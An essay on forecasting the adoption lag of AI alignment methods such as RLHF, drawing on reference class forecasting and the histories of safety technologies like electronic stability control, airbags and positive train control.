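# Forecasting how fast alignment methods will be adopted from the history of safety technologies

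## Using past safety technologies to forecast the uptake of alignment methods

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or for checking whether it does. A new method does no good until a company that builds AI systems uses it, and in other fields safety technologies have often taken years or decades to go from invention to general use. A forecaster can try to estimate the delay for the next alignment method by measuring those past delays and expecting a similar one, with some allowance for how fast AI moves.

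The speed of adoption matters to anyone choosing between methods. Suppose a funder can support either a modest technique that a company could add to its existing training within months, or an ambitious one that needs years of research. If the systems the funder is worried about arrive in four years, the ambitious technique is worth little unless companies adopt it almost as soon as it works. *Three kinds of competitiveness*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, treats part of this problem as "date competitiveness", meaning whether a method is ready in time. Value learning (training advanced AIs to have human values) scores very well there on performance and fairly well on cost, but poorly on date because it is probably harder to get right than the alternatives. Readiness is only part of the wait. The rest is the adoption lag, which is the time between a stated starting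 event, such as first publication, and a stated level of use.

### Who adopts an alignment method, and at what cost

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Other methods monitor the finished system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls training and design work "forward alignment" and puts monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls under "backward alignment", which limits harm even when a system is imperfectly aligned. The definition used here includes training and monitoring but leaves out governance, since a licensing rule is not a technique that a company applies to a model. The adoption lag is probably shorter for monitoring, because a company can attach a monitor to a model it already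 sells, whereas a new training method usually has to wait for a training run.

The decision to adopt an alignment method rests mostly with the few frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy, but fewer are at the frontier, since the list includes Naver and G42 as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments also have some influence, through measures such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53, both of which the paper mentions.

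Much thinking about adoption assumes that developers weigh each method's safety benefits against its drawbacks and adopt those with the best tradeoffs. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, a group that develops AI safety techniques, argues that this assumption fits developers that are concerned about safety but in a hurry, and companies whose safety-minded staff can negotiate for the changes they choose. It fits badly when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The developer then tries to satisfy those people, and a method's adoption may depend more on whether they can understand and verify it than on how much it improves safety. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both plan to have AI systems do alignment research, but *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* questions whether companies will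 use those systems for alignment when the time comes, or mostly to make AI more capable.

Cost still matters in all these situations. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a developer accepts by using an alignment method. Despite the name it is not only a matter of money: LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time and extra computation too. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separated three components in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

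- The performance tax is what the model loses in ability. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computation needed to win the loss back, so a model that must produce two answers and keep the better one, just to match its unaligned rival, carries a tax of 100%.
- The development tax covers researchers' time, computing and pay for human raters. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, his rough guess was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
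- The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between a raw model and a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 this took about nine months, and later about three, once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

The figures are old, but the reasoning about incentives holds up better. Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers. The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and developers have a reason to adopt a method that customers like even if they don't care about safety.

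More recent measurements suggest that the tax varies considerably between methods. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training data, making up about 1% of the total. On questions that offered an aligned and a misaligned action, the model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, while its average performance across seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from adding the documents in the last tenth of training, so a developer would not have to restart training from scratch. The model had only 6.9 billion parameters, however, and the tax on a frontier model could be different. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model on two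 sets of safety data, and the safer of the two resulting models lost more general ability.

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano two ways to get a method with an alignment tax into use. One is to get developers to bear the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and the other is to reduce it through research. Both take time, which an estimate of the adoption lag has to include.

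### The outside view

The idea of forecasting from past cases has its roots in psychology. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the author and plot are singular information, while the sales of other novels are distributional. People rely mainly on singular information even when they have little of it, and Kahneman and Tversky thought this neglect of distributional information was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

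One consequence is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of delays. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 60%. The remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take instead of listing the mishaps. Forecasters now call predicting from the outcomes of similar cases the outside view, and predicting from the details of the case at hand the inside view.

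Kahneman had made the mistake himself, on a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts that the team expected to need between 18 and 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and the expert could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. The team went ahead anyway and finished eight years later. The 40% matter here because developers may never adopt some alignment methods, and a forecast based only on technologies that succeeded would leave out that possibility.

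Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the outside view into a working procedure for public projects under the name reference class forecasting. The reference class is the set of past cases whose outcomes are used to forecast a new one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a real comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
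3. Place the new project in the distribution.

For British road building, Flyvbjerg used a class of 172 completed projects. Four in five had overrun their budgets by 32% or less. A planner can use these overruns to decide how much to set aside for a new motorway without predicting what will go wrong on it. If the motorway is budgeted at £100 million, setting aside £132 million gives an 80% chance of covering the cost, and £115 million gives a 50% chance.

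The third step reintroduces the details of the new case, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule for how much weight to give them. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. If the publisher could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough index of predictive skill would be 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast keeps 0.6 of the distance from the average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. A publisher with no predictive skill should forecast 4,000 for every book of this kind.

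The authors admitted that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically. By 2006 Flyvbjerg could cite experiments in which outside-view questions made people's forecasts more accurate. In his example, however, students rated their own academic prospects, which is quite different from predicting what an AI company will do.

Adoption also differs from a road's cost overrun, which is a single number per project, because it builds up gradually. A diffusion curve plots the share of potential users who have adopted a technology against time. It is typically S-shaped, rising slowly while few people know or trust the technology, steeply once early users' experience persuades others, and hardly at all when few people are left to persuade. It is often modeled with the logistic formula, share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the final share, m is the midpoint in time and r is the steepness.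 Going from 10% to 90% of the final share takes about 4.4/r, which is nearly nine years if r is 0.5 per year. The forecaster has to choose which point on the curve marks the end of the adoption lag, and this choice can change the estimated lag by years. For alignment methods, the curve would look more like a staircase because there are few frontier developers. If there were eight, for example, each new adopter would raise the share by 12.5 percentage points.

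### The argument in four premises

To forecast the uptake of alignment methods in this way, a forecaster has to accept four premises:

1. Forecasters can measure past adoption lags on a common scale.
2. Some past cases resemble alignment methods in the respects that set the lag.
3. The lags of those cases vary little enough to be informative.
4. Forecasters can correct for the known differences, above all the speed of AI development.

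Past safety technologies can supply a date or a probability for the uptake of alignment methods only if their histories are measured on a common scale. Without one, they can still supply a checklist of things that cause delay. Flyvbjerg's road figures share a scale, since they all measure the overrun in constant prices against the budget at the decision to build. Histories of technology seldom do. One historian may count from a patent to the first sale and another from the first sale to a legal requirement, and a median taken over both would partly reflect the historians' choices of what to measure. Even for construction, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls finding projects with valid data the hardest part of the work. Finding enough cases is also a problem, because *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written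 for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 past projects as a typical minimum.

Past safety technologies may not resemble alignment methods closely enough to serve as a reference class. Kahneman and Tversky themselves named the time a novel product takes to reach the market as a hard case, because the instances look too different to compare. Flyvbjerg likewise conceded that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Changing the unit can help. Percentage overruns are easier to compare across technologies than absolute costs, and lags counted in product generations may be easier to compare than lags counted in years. If the past cases are still too different, their distribution doesn't apply to alignment methods. The forecaster then has to take the inside view and reason from the method's alignment tax, the developers' incentives and the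 remaining engineering work, which tends to produce overconfident forecasts.

If adoption lags vary too much among past safety technologies, an honest forecast based on them will be too wide to be of much use. Knowing a lot about the new alignment method narrows the forecast less than one might hope. Kahneman and Tversky note that, under standard statistical assumptions, the interval for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the interval for its class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.4 narrows the interval by only 8%, and halving the interval requires a correlation of about 0.87.

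How much spread is too much depends on the decision. If dangerous systems arrive in four years, a class with lags of five to fifty years would be very informative to the funder despite its spread, because every case in it comes too late. A class with lags of one to seven years would leave open whether adoption will come in time, because its range includes lags both shorter and longer than four years. A wide distribution can also keep a confident expert from giving too narrow a range. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the true value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time.

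*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) makes explicit the method's default assumption that a new project will do no better or worse than its predecessors. Adjustments come afterwards. Flyvbjerg would let managers use a smaller allowance only if they had evidence that they were significantly better at estimating costs than their colleagues had been. It seems fair to ask for similar evidence from anyone who claims that AI developers will adopt safety technologies faster than carmakers did, even if adoption lags have generally shortened over time.

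The size of the correction could easily affect the forecast more than the historical lag does. Dividing a ten-year lag by two gives five years, which is too late for the funder, while dividing it by ten gives one year, which is well in time. If nobody can justify a particular divisor, past lags give at best an upper bound on the forecast. Even that requires every difference between AI and the older technologies to speed up adoption, and a heavy alignment tax in a crowded market would slow it down.

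## When an adoption lag starts and ends

Measuring past adoption lags on a common scale, as the first premise requires, is difficult because most technologies offer several possible starting dates and end dates. The clock could start with the idea, the first working prototype, the first published evidence of benefit or the first sale. It could stop at any of these points:

- First deployment: a product or model that outsiders rely on uses the technology for the first time.
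- Standard practice: most of the relevant makers use it in most of their current products.
- Mandate: the law requires it from a certain date.
- Near-complete presence in the installed base: nearly all units in use have it, including the old ones.
- Correct use: people keep it switched on and use it as intended.

### Stability control, from first sale to 95% of cars

Electronic stability control (ESC) is a useful test because US registration data can be used to count the cars that have it. When a car stops going where the driver is steering, a computer senses this and brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to bring the car back into line (Webb, 2025, *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*). Webb, who works for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that ESC cuts the risk of a crash that begins with a single vehicle rolling over by about 48%, so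 a weak benefit is unlikely to explain its slow spread.

Most of the dates come from *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit that studies insurance losses from motor vehicles. Carmakers introduced ESC in model year 1995. NHTSA required it on new light vehicles from September 2011, and by model year 2017 it was standard on every model line. The last to get it were very large pickups that were too heavy for the original rule to cover. In 2023 ESC was available on 80% of registered vehicles, and HLDI expects that share to reach 95% in 2034.

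HLDI has no row for standard practice, but its figures show that ESC was standard on only 23% of series in model year 2004. From September 2011 the law required makers of light vehicles to install it, so ESC became standard practice between those dates.

The starting date is less clear. The idea and the first prototype must both predate 1995, so counting from either would lengthen every lag. For evidence of benefit, Webb cites NHTSA's 2007 regulatory analysis, which found ESC highly effective at preventing crashes in which a single vehicle loses control and leaves the road. The first published evidence is probably older, since regulators usually act on earlier studies. The table therefore uses 1995 as an early starting date and 2007 as a late one.

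| End point | Date | Years from first sale (1995) | Years from NHTSA's analysis (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deployment | Model year 1995 | 0 | 12 years before it |
| Standard practice | Between 2004 and 2011 | 9 to 16 | 4 at most |
| Mandate in force | September 2011 | 16 | 4 |
| Standard on every series | Model year 2017 | 22 | 10 |
| Available on 80% of registered vehicles | 2023 | 28 | 16 |
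| Available on 95% (forecast) | 2034 | 39 | 27 |

A historian could correctly report ESC's adoption lag as 4, 16, 22 or 39 years, depending on the start and end points. If one historian measured ESC from the 2007 analysis to the mandate and another measured a different technology from first sale to 95% of cars, the second technology would look almost ten times slower even if both had spread at the same speed.

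Even the date of the mandate can be unclear, though it seems the easiest to find. Webb's abstract gives the start date as September 2011 for newly built vehicles, while the executive summary of the same document gives September 2012. Regulators also issue a mandate before manufacturers must comply with it. NHTSA issued the final rule in 2007, so a forecaster who counted to that decision would get a lag of 12 years instead of 16.

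Correct use is easy to establish for ESC. It acts by itself, and Webb notes that the driver often does not notice, so a car that has ESC probably uses it. Correct use is harder to establish for lane departure mitigation, which corrects a car that is drifting out of its lane, because the system can be switched off. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, reports checks on cars at dealerships. The system was switched on in an average of 51% of the cars that had it in a 2018 study, and 87% in a 2024 study. Ending the lag at installation would have counted all the systems in the earlier study as adopted, although about half were switched off.

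### How HLDI gets from new cars to all cars

In 2004 ESC was standard or optional on 37% of new vehicle series but on only 7% of registered vehicles. The gap exists partly because HLDI counts each series once, however well it sells, and safety features tend to appear first on luxury cars that sell in small numbers. It also exists because old cars stay on the road. The average American passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, up about 10% in a decade, according to the National Safety Council.

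To forecast the share of all registered vehicles with a feature, HLDI has to model how new cars replace old ones. Its 2024 bulletin does this in four steps:

1. Match a list of features, by make, series and model year, to the number of vehicles registered in each year.
2. Project new registrations from the average of five recent years (leaving out 2020 because of the pandemic), with growth of 0.7% a year.
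3. Project how many old vehicles will disappear, using the average rate at which vehicles of each age left the register over the past 30 years. HLDI slows this rate by 0.19% for each new model year, because cars are lasting longer.
4. Fit a regression to the past shares, with calendar year and model year as the only predictors, and extend it to 2050.

The fitted curve approaches 100% without reaching it and grows very slowly after about 95%. HLDI says it does not know how the last 5% will behave, since no feature has reached 100% yet and some people keep old cars as collectables. It therefore forecasts when a feature will reach 95%.

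A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The share of vehicles without ESC fell from 53% in 2014 to 20% in 2023, or by about a tenth of the remaining share each year. At that rate it would fall to 5% after another 13 years, in 2036, which is two years later than HLDI's forecast. Carmakers have almost no effect on this estimate, because they had finished adopting ESC by 2017 and the rest of the lag is the time people take to get rid of their old cars.

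HLDI's shares also depend on whether they count all vehicles on which a feature was "available" (standard or optional) or only those that were "equipped" with it (actually had it). In 2008, 9.7% of registered vehicles had ESC as standard and another 10.8% belonged to series that offered it as an option. ESC was therefore available on 20.5% of vehicles, but the share equipped with it could have been anywhere from 9.7% to 20.5%.

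HLDI now also estimates the share of vehicles equipped with most features. Thirteen manufacturers supplied vehicle identification numbers that show which cars had the options, and HLDI extends the results to other makes by model year, size, class and price. In 2023, rear parking sensors were available on 58% of vehicles, but only 47% were equipped with them. Across all the features, the estimated date at which half the fleet has a feature is one to five years later when HLDI counts equipped vehicles instead of availability.

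HLDI had no data to estimate how many vehicles were equipped with ESC, so both the 80% and the 2034 forecast are for availability. The overstatement should shrink as cars from before the mandate leave the road, but it makes ESC adoption look faster than that of features with an equipped estimate. The two terms are easy to confuse. In the results of the bulletin's 2015 edition, HLDI forecasts that ESC will be "standard or optional" on 95% of vehicles in 2032, but in the discussion it writes that 95% of the fleet will be "equipped" with ESC that year.

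### The forecast moved by five years

HLDI first estimated these lags in 2012. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet's *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years Before Available* (2012) reported its figure for ESC as 34 years from introduction to 95% of vehicles, or about 2029. The date has moved since then, in the 2015 bulletin and in the editions of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024:

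| Edition | Vehicles with ESC available | Assumed growth in new registrations | Forecast for 95% | Lag from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47% (in 2014) | 2.0% a year | 2032 | 37 years |
| 2020 | 69% (in 2019) | 1.2% a year | 2033 | 38 years |
| 2022 | 75% (in 2021) | 0.5% a year | 2035 | 40 years |
| 2023 | 78% (in 2022) | 0.2% a year | 2035 | 40 years |
| 2024 | 80% (in 2023) | 0.7% a year | 2034 | 39 years |

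The lag grew from 34 years to 39 even though the mandate was already in force when HLDI made its first estimate. The bulletins' assumptions suggest that lower expected new-car sales explain at least part of the increase, though other inputs also changed between editions. When HLDI expected fewer new cars, the 95% date moved later, and when it raised its growth assumption slightly in 2024, the date moved a year earlier. In the 2020 edition, HLDI also modeled a repeat of the 2007–09 recession, which alone delayed the date from 2033 to 2035.

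The 2012 forecast was much more accurate for the nearer years. It predicted that half of all vehicles would have ESC in 2015, about 20 years after its introduction, and 47% had it in 2014. Errors build up in the later years of the forecast, which depend on decades of car sales. HLDI published another update in May 2025, but the National Safety Council's summary of it covers newer features, such as rear cameras (forecast to be on 78% of vehicles by 2029), and not ESC.

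The lag of 39 years to 95% of cars is thus partly a model's output. HLDI has observed only that the lag is longer than 28 years. ESC is a censored case at this end point, meaning that it had not reached 95% when the data ended, so only its minimum lag is known. Listing 39 years beside a completed case without a note would present a forecast as an observed lag.

### Seventeen years in medicine

The best-known figure for an adoption lag comes from medicine, where people often say that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed the literature on such lags and found 23 papers, few of which were comparable.

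Three sources arrived at 17 years, but they measured different things. Balas and Boren measured the time from original research to implementation. Grant and colleagues traced citations back through four generations of papers on newborn care and found lags of 13 to 21 years, depending on the treatment. Wratschko gave 17 years as the top of a range for the time from discovering a drug to selling it. Morris and colleagues wondered whether the agreement was a coincidence. One possible explanation is that citation indexes and people's memories only go back so far, which limits how long a lag researchers can find.

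Only one of the tabulated lags, the one from Balas and Boren, ended with implementation. Most of the others ended earlier, at a publication, a guideline or a regulator's approval, presumably because those events leave a dated document. A lag measured this way can be too short, since doctors may ignore a guideline for years, or too long, since they sometimes start using a treatment before the guideline or even before there is evidence for it. Doctors gave lidocaine to heart attack patients as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. For clot-dissolving drugs, which did work, a review of the evidence led to a standard recommendation only after six years.

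The Balas and Boren figure was also a sum of average durations for separate stages, taken from separate studies. One component came from a study that had found a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculated that allowing for this range raises the total from 17 years to as much as 23.

Adding up the typical lags for each stage of adoption can give the wrong total even when each lag is correct. Suppose three technologies took 1, 2 and 9 years to reach first deployment, and then 9, 2 and 1 years to become standard practice. The median of each stage is 2 years, so adding the medians gives 4 years. But the three technologies took 10, 4 and 10 years in total, with a median of 10. Means can be added, but only if every stage covers the same cases, and stages taken from separate studies do not.

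Mistakes of this size matter to funders. An earlier study estimated that the health gains from British heart research gave a yearly return of 9%, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate was 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

A forecaster can't tell from any of this how long an AI developer will take. The medical figure shows that a number can become famous and look well confirmed before people agree on what it measures. The first premise therefore fails for lags copied from the existing literature, but it can still hold if one person dates every case again from the original records, using the same rule.

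### A dating rule for alignment methods

For alignment methods, a workable rule records three intervals for every case:

1. From publication to first deployment.
2. From first deployment to standard practice among frontier developers.
3. From publication to mandate.

Publication here means the first public description of the method that includes a working demonstration. The idea for a method is a poor starting event because someone can nearly always find an older one, usually only in hindsight, and a forecaster needs an event that can be recognised when it happens. First sale is too late because it leaves out the years in which no company used the method, which may be the most important years for a forecaster.

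The three intervals are measured separately because different things probably drive them. The first depends largely on engineering and one developer's willingness to go first, the second on whether competitors follow, and the third on politics. The third runs from publication to the date a mandate takes effect, since a mandate can come before standard practice, long after it, or never. If nobody has mandated the method yet, the entry is the time since publication, marked as censored.

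The rule leaves out the installed base. Including it would add decades to the lag for cars, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, though not if people have downloaded the model. The rule also leaves out whether a method is used correctly, because outsiders would find that hard to tell. This is a more serious omission, since a company can install a monitor and then ignore its alerts, much as drivers switched off lane departure mitigation. It may also be difficult to date when a method became standard practice, because developers do not always disclose how they train their models. Where the evidence only narrows a date down to a period, as with ESC between 2004 and 2011, the record should include the start and end of that period.

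To estimate the total time from publication to standard practice, a forecaster should add the first two intervals within each case and then take the median of those totals.

The adoption lag for RLHF depends heavily on which event starts it. RLHF's first deployment can be dated to January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for outside developers. The lag is more than 13 years if it starts in 2008, when Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published a method for training a software agent with a person's praise and criticism. It is about four and a half years if it starts in June 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents in video games and simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of clips. It is two years and four months if it starts in September 2019, when OpenAI researchers published the first results with language models. If the lag starts with evidence of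 a clear benefit, a good candidate is September 2020, when OpenAI reported that people preferred its RLHF-trained model's summaries to ones written by humans, and the lag is then only 16 months.

Under the rule, the lag would start in 2017, though a specialist could argue for an earlier start based on previous work on learning from comparisons. Counting from 2017, the first interval is about four and a half years. The third has lasted more than nine years and has not ended, because no major AI law requires developers to use RLHF.

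The 2019 date is worth recording too. A funder who expects dangerous systems in four years would conclude from the 2017 date that a method like RLHF will arrive slightly too late, but from the 2019 date that it will arrive with more than a year to spare. The right date to use depends on how far the new method has got. The funder should count from 2017 if it has only worked in video games, and from 2019 if it already works on language models.

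## How long physical safety technologies took to be adopted

Ten well-known physical safety technologies, dated by this rule, took between 1 and 57 years to go from a working demonstration to a mandate. In the table, first deployment means the first use anywhere, except for automatic emergency braking, where it means the first sale in the United States. The dates for standard practice and the mandate refer to Britain for the miner's lamp and to the United States for the others.

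| Technology | Working demonstration | First deployment | Standard practice | Mandate in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner's safety lamp | 1815 | 1816 | No clear date | 1872, near explosive gas |
| Railway air brake | 1869 | 1869 | About 1899, on freight cars | 1900 |
| Three-point seat belt | 1959 | 1959 | 1968 to 1973 | 1973 |
| Airbag | 1968 | 1973 | About 1992 | 1997 |
| Ground proximity warning | About 1970 | About 1972 | 1975 | 1975 |
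| Airborne collision avoidance | 1981 | About 1987 | 1991 to 1993 | 1993 |
| Positive train control | About 1988 | 2001 | 2018 to 2020 | 2020 |
| Tractor rollover protection | About 1955 | By 1959 | 1985 | 1976, for employees |
| Automatic emergency braking | No clear date | Model year 2006 | 2015 to 2023 | None yet (due 2029) |
| Permissive action links | About 1961 | 1962 | Mid-1960s, in Europe | 1962 |

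The wire gauze around a safety lamp's flame keeps the flame from igniting gas in a coal mine. The air brake lets the engineer brake every car of a train at once. Before it, brakemen worked the brakes by hand from the roofs of the cars. Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers in the same 1893 law. The automatic coupler, which Eli Janney had patented in 1873, joins cars without a worker standing between them. Ground proximity warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly into the ground, and airborne collision avoidance systems tell crews on converging courses to climb or descend. Rollover protection is a frame or cab that keeps an overturning tractor from crushing its driver. Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons.

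Official documents and news reports support most of the dates for train control and emergency braking, and the history of the airbag rule up to 1986. The other dates are commonly cited but still need checking against the original records, and some are probably off by a year or two, especially those marked "about". Because all ten technologies eventually spread, their lags are probably shorter than those of safety inventions in general.

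### Where the spread comes from

The intervals below are in years. Where a date is a range, the summary rows use its midpoint.

| Technology | Demonstration to first deployment | First deployment to standard practice | Demonstration to mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner's safety lamp | Under 1 | Unknown | 57 |
| Railway air brake | Under 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Three-point seat belt | Under 1 | 9 to 14 | 14 |
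| Airbag | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Ground proximity warning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Airborne collision avoidance | 6 | 4 to 6 | 12 |
| Positive train control | 13 | 17 to 19 | 32 |
| Tractor rollover protection | 4 | 26 | 21 |
| Automatic emergency braking | Unknown | 9 to 17 | At least 20, from first sale |
| Permissive action links | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Range** | Under 1 to 13 | 3 to 30 | 1 to 57 |
| **Median** | 2 | 13 | 22 |
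| **Longest divided by shortest** | More than 13 | 10 | 57 |

Emergency braking is a censored case because its mandate has not yet taken effect, but the outcome will change the median only slightly. The median is 22 years if the 2029 deadline holds, 23 if regulators move it to 2031, and 25 if no mandate ever takes effect. The ratio of the longest time to the shortest depends much more on which cases are included. Without the two extreme cases, the lamp and the nuclear locks, it falls from 57 to about 6.

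Most of the variation arises after first deployment. For the eight technologies with both intervals, let A be the years from demonstration to first deployment and B the years from there to standard practice. The variance of the total is then

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B).

B accounts for about 81% of the total variance and A for about 14%. The remaining 5% comes from a slight tendency for A and B to be long in the same cases. These shares are rough because there are only eight cases, but a forecaster who knew exactly when the first company would adopt a technology would probably still know little about when the others would follow.

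The same eight technologies took a median of 18 years from demonstration to standard practice. Four took roughly 12 years or less and the other four took 24 or more, so one more case could change the median considerably. Counting emergency braking from its first sale would lower it to 13 years.

### Airbags

Inventors in Germany and the United States patented inflatable cushions for cars in the early 1950s, but the cushions lacked a sensor and inflator fast enough to be useful in a crash. The parts supplier Eaton, Yale & Towne described a working system in 1968, and General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. The lag to first deployment is 5 years counting from the 1968 system, but would be 20 counting from the patents.

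Volvo began selling cars with the three-point belt in 1959, and the first US rule, in 1967, only required carmakers to install belts. Few people wore them, so the Department of Transportation turned to "passive restraints", which protect people who do nothing. These included airbags and automatic belts, which stay attached to the door and wrap around the occupant when it closes. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) puts belt use at only 86% even in 2012, more than half a century after the three-point belt went on sale.

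It then took almost three decades to settle the matter. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court's opinion on one of the reversals, counted about 60 rulemaking notices by that point. The main turns were these:

- The department proposed passive restraints in 1969, and in 1972 it set a deadline of August 1975 for all front seats. In the meantime carmakers could install an interlock that kept a car from starting until its occupants had fastened their belts. Most chose the interlock, which was so unpopular that Congress prohibited such a requirement in 1974.
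- In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, suspended the passive restraint requirement after a year's extension. He found the technology feasible and affordable, but he expected the public to resist it.
- His successor, Brock Adams, restored the requirement within months, with a phase-in that would reach all cars by model year 1984. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.
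- In 1981, with the car industry in difficulty, NHTSA withdrew the requirement again. It had assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them that way, so NHTSA no longer expected much benefit for the $1 billion cost.

The Court ruled that NHTSA had not justified the withdrawal. The rule that followed required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in from September 1986, according to a later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. Carmakers could still meet the rule with belts instead of airbags. Congress did not require airbags specifically until 1991, and the requirement applied to all new cars from September 1997. By then most new cars already had a driver's airbag, partly because buyers had started to want them.

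Politics and a cheaper substitute caused this delay much more than engineering did. If the 1972 decision had held, new cars would have had passive restraints seven years after the first working airbag, although many of these would probably have been automatic belts. Flaws in the technology can hardly explain the 22 years between the first deadline and the one that finally applied to airbags, even though some airbags in the 1990s still inflated hard enough to kill children.

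The repeated reversals may also have slowed the carmakers, because a company that has prepared for a cancelled deadline has less reason to hurry for the next one. White notes that the industry spent several years preparing for the 1977 rule before NHTSA withdrew it.

### Positive train control

Positive train control uses radio signals and trackside equipment to stop a train that is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast or run through a misaligned switch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018), Congress asked for a study of automatic controls as early as 1906, and in 1922 regulators ordered 49 railroads to install them on about 5,000 miles of track. By 1947, simpler systems, which could stop a train whose engineer ignored a signal, covered more than 14,100 miles.

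Adoption then declined. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule implementing the later mandate, explains that passenger traffic fell after the Second World War and that regulators let railroads abandon many of the systems, which were expensive to maintain. An S-shaped diffusion curve doesn't allow for such a decline. A forecaster who looked only at 1922 to 1947 would have expected nearly complete coverage long before 2020.

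In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study automatic control. It repeated such requests for decades. The freight railroads tested digital systems in the late 1980s with fairly good results, but never installed them widely because of their cost.

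The Federal Railroad Administration agreed that the price was high, telling Congress in 1994 and again in 2004 that the direct safety benefits did not justify a mandate. According to Associated Press data in KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, crashes that train control could have prevented, starting with Darien, had caused 298 deaths, 6,763 injuries and nearly $385 million in property damage. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of full installation at about $14 billion. Even if the system had been running since 1969 and had prevented all 298 deaths, that would be about $47 million per death, which makes the railroads' reluctance look less like negligence. This estimate leaves out injuries, which would strengthen the case for the system, and maintenance, which would weaken it.

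Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, adopted train control faster where it also allowed trains to run at higher speeds. It installed one system between New Haven and Boston from 2000 to 2002, as part of a service that reaches 150 miles per hour, and put another into service in Michigan in 2001. Regulators then let the Michigan trains go faster as experience accumulated. Deployment remained slow on the freight network, where railroads had no comparable reward.

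A crash at Chatsworth, California, on September 12, 2008, changed the freight railroads' plans. A commuter train ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Thirty-four days later, President Bush signed a law requiring train control. The crash sped up only the last step, because the bill dated from May 2007 and both chambers had already passed versions of it. An earlier crash in South Carolina in 2005, in which leaking chlorine killed nine people, had helped to prompt the bill.

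The law gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control (PTC). In early 2013 a federal official could name only four that might be on schedule, and Congress later extended the deadline to 2018, or to 2020 for railroads that had installed the hardware. Installation was difficult partly because railroads run trains on each other's track, so one company's locomotives had to work with another's signals. Luczak's *100% PTC* counts 41 railroads under the mandate and nearly 100 organisations involved. The railroads also needed radio spectrum, which was scarce in cities. In the winter of 2017–18, people died in two Amtrak crashes on track where crews were still installing the system.

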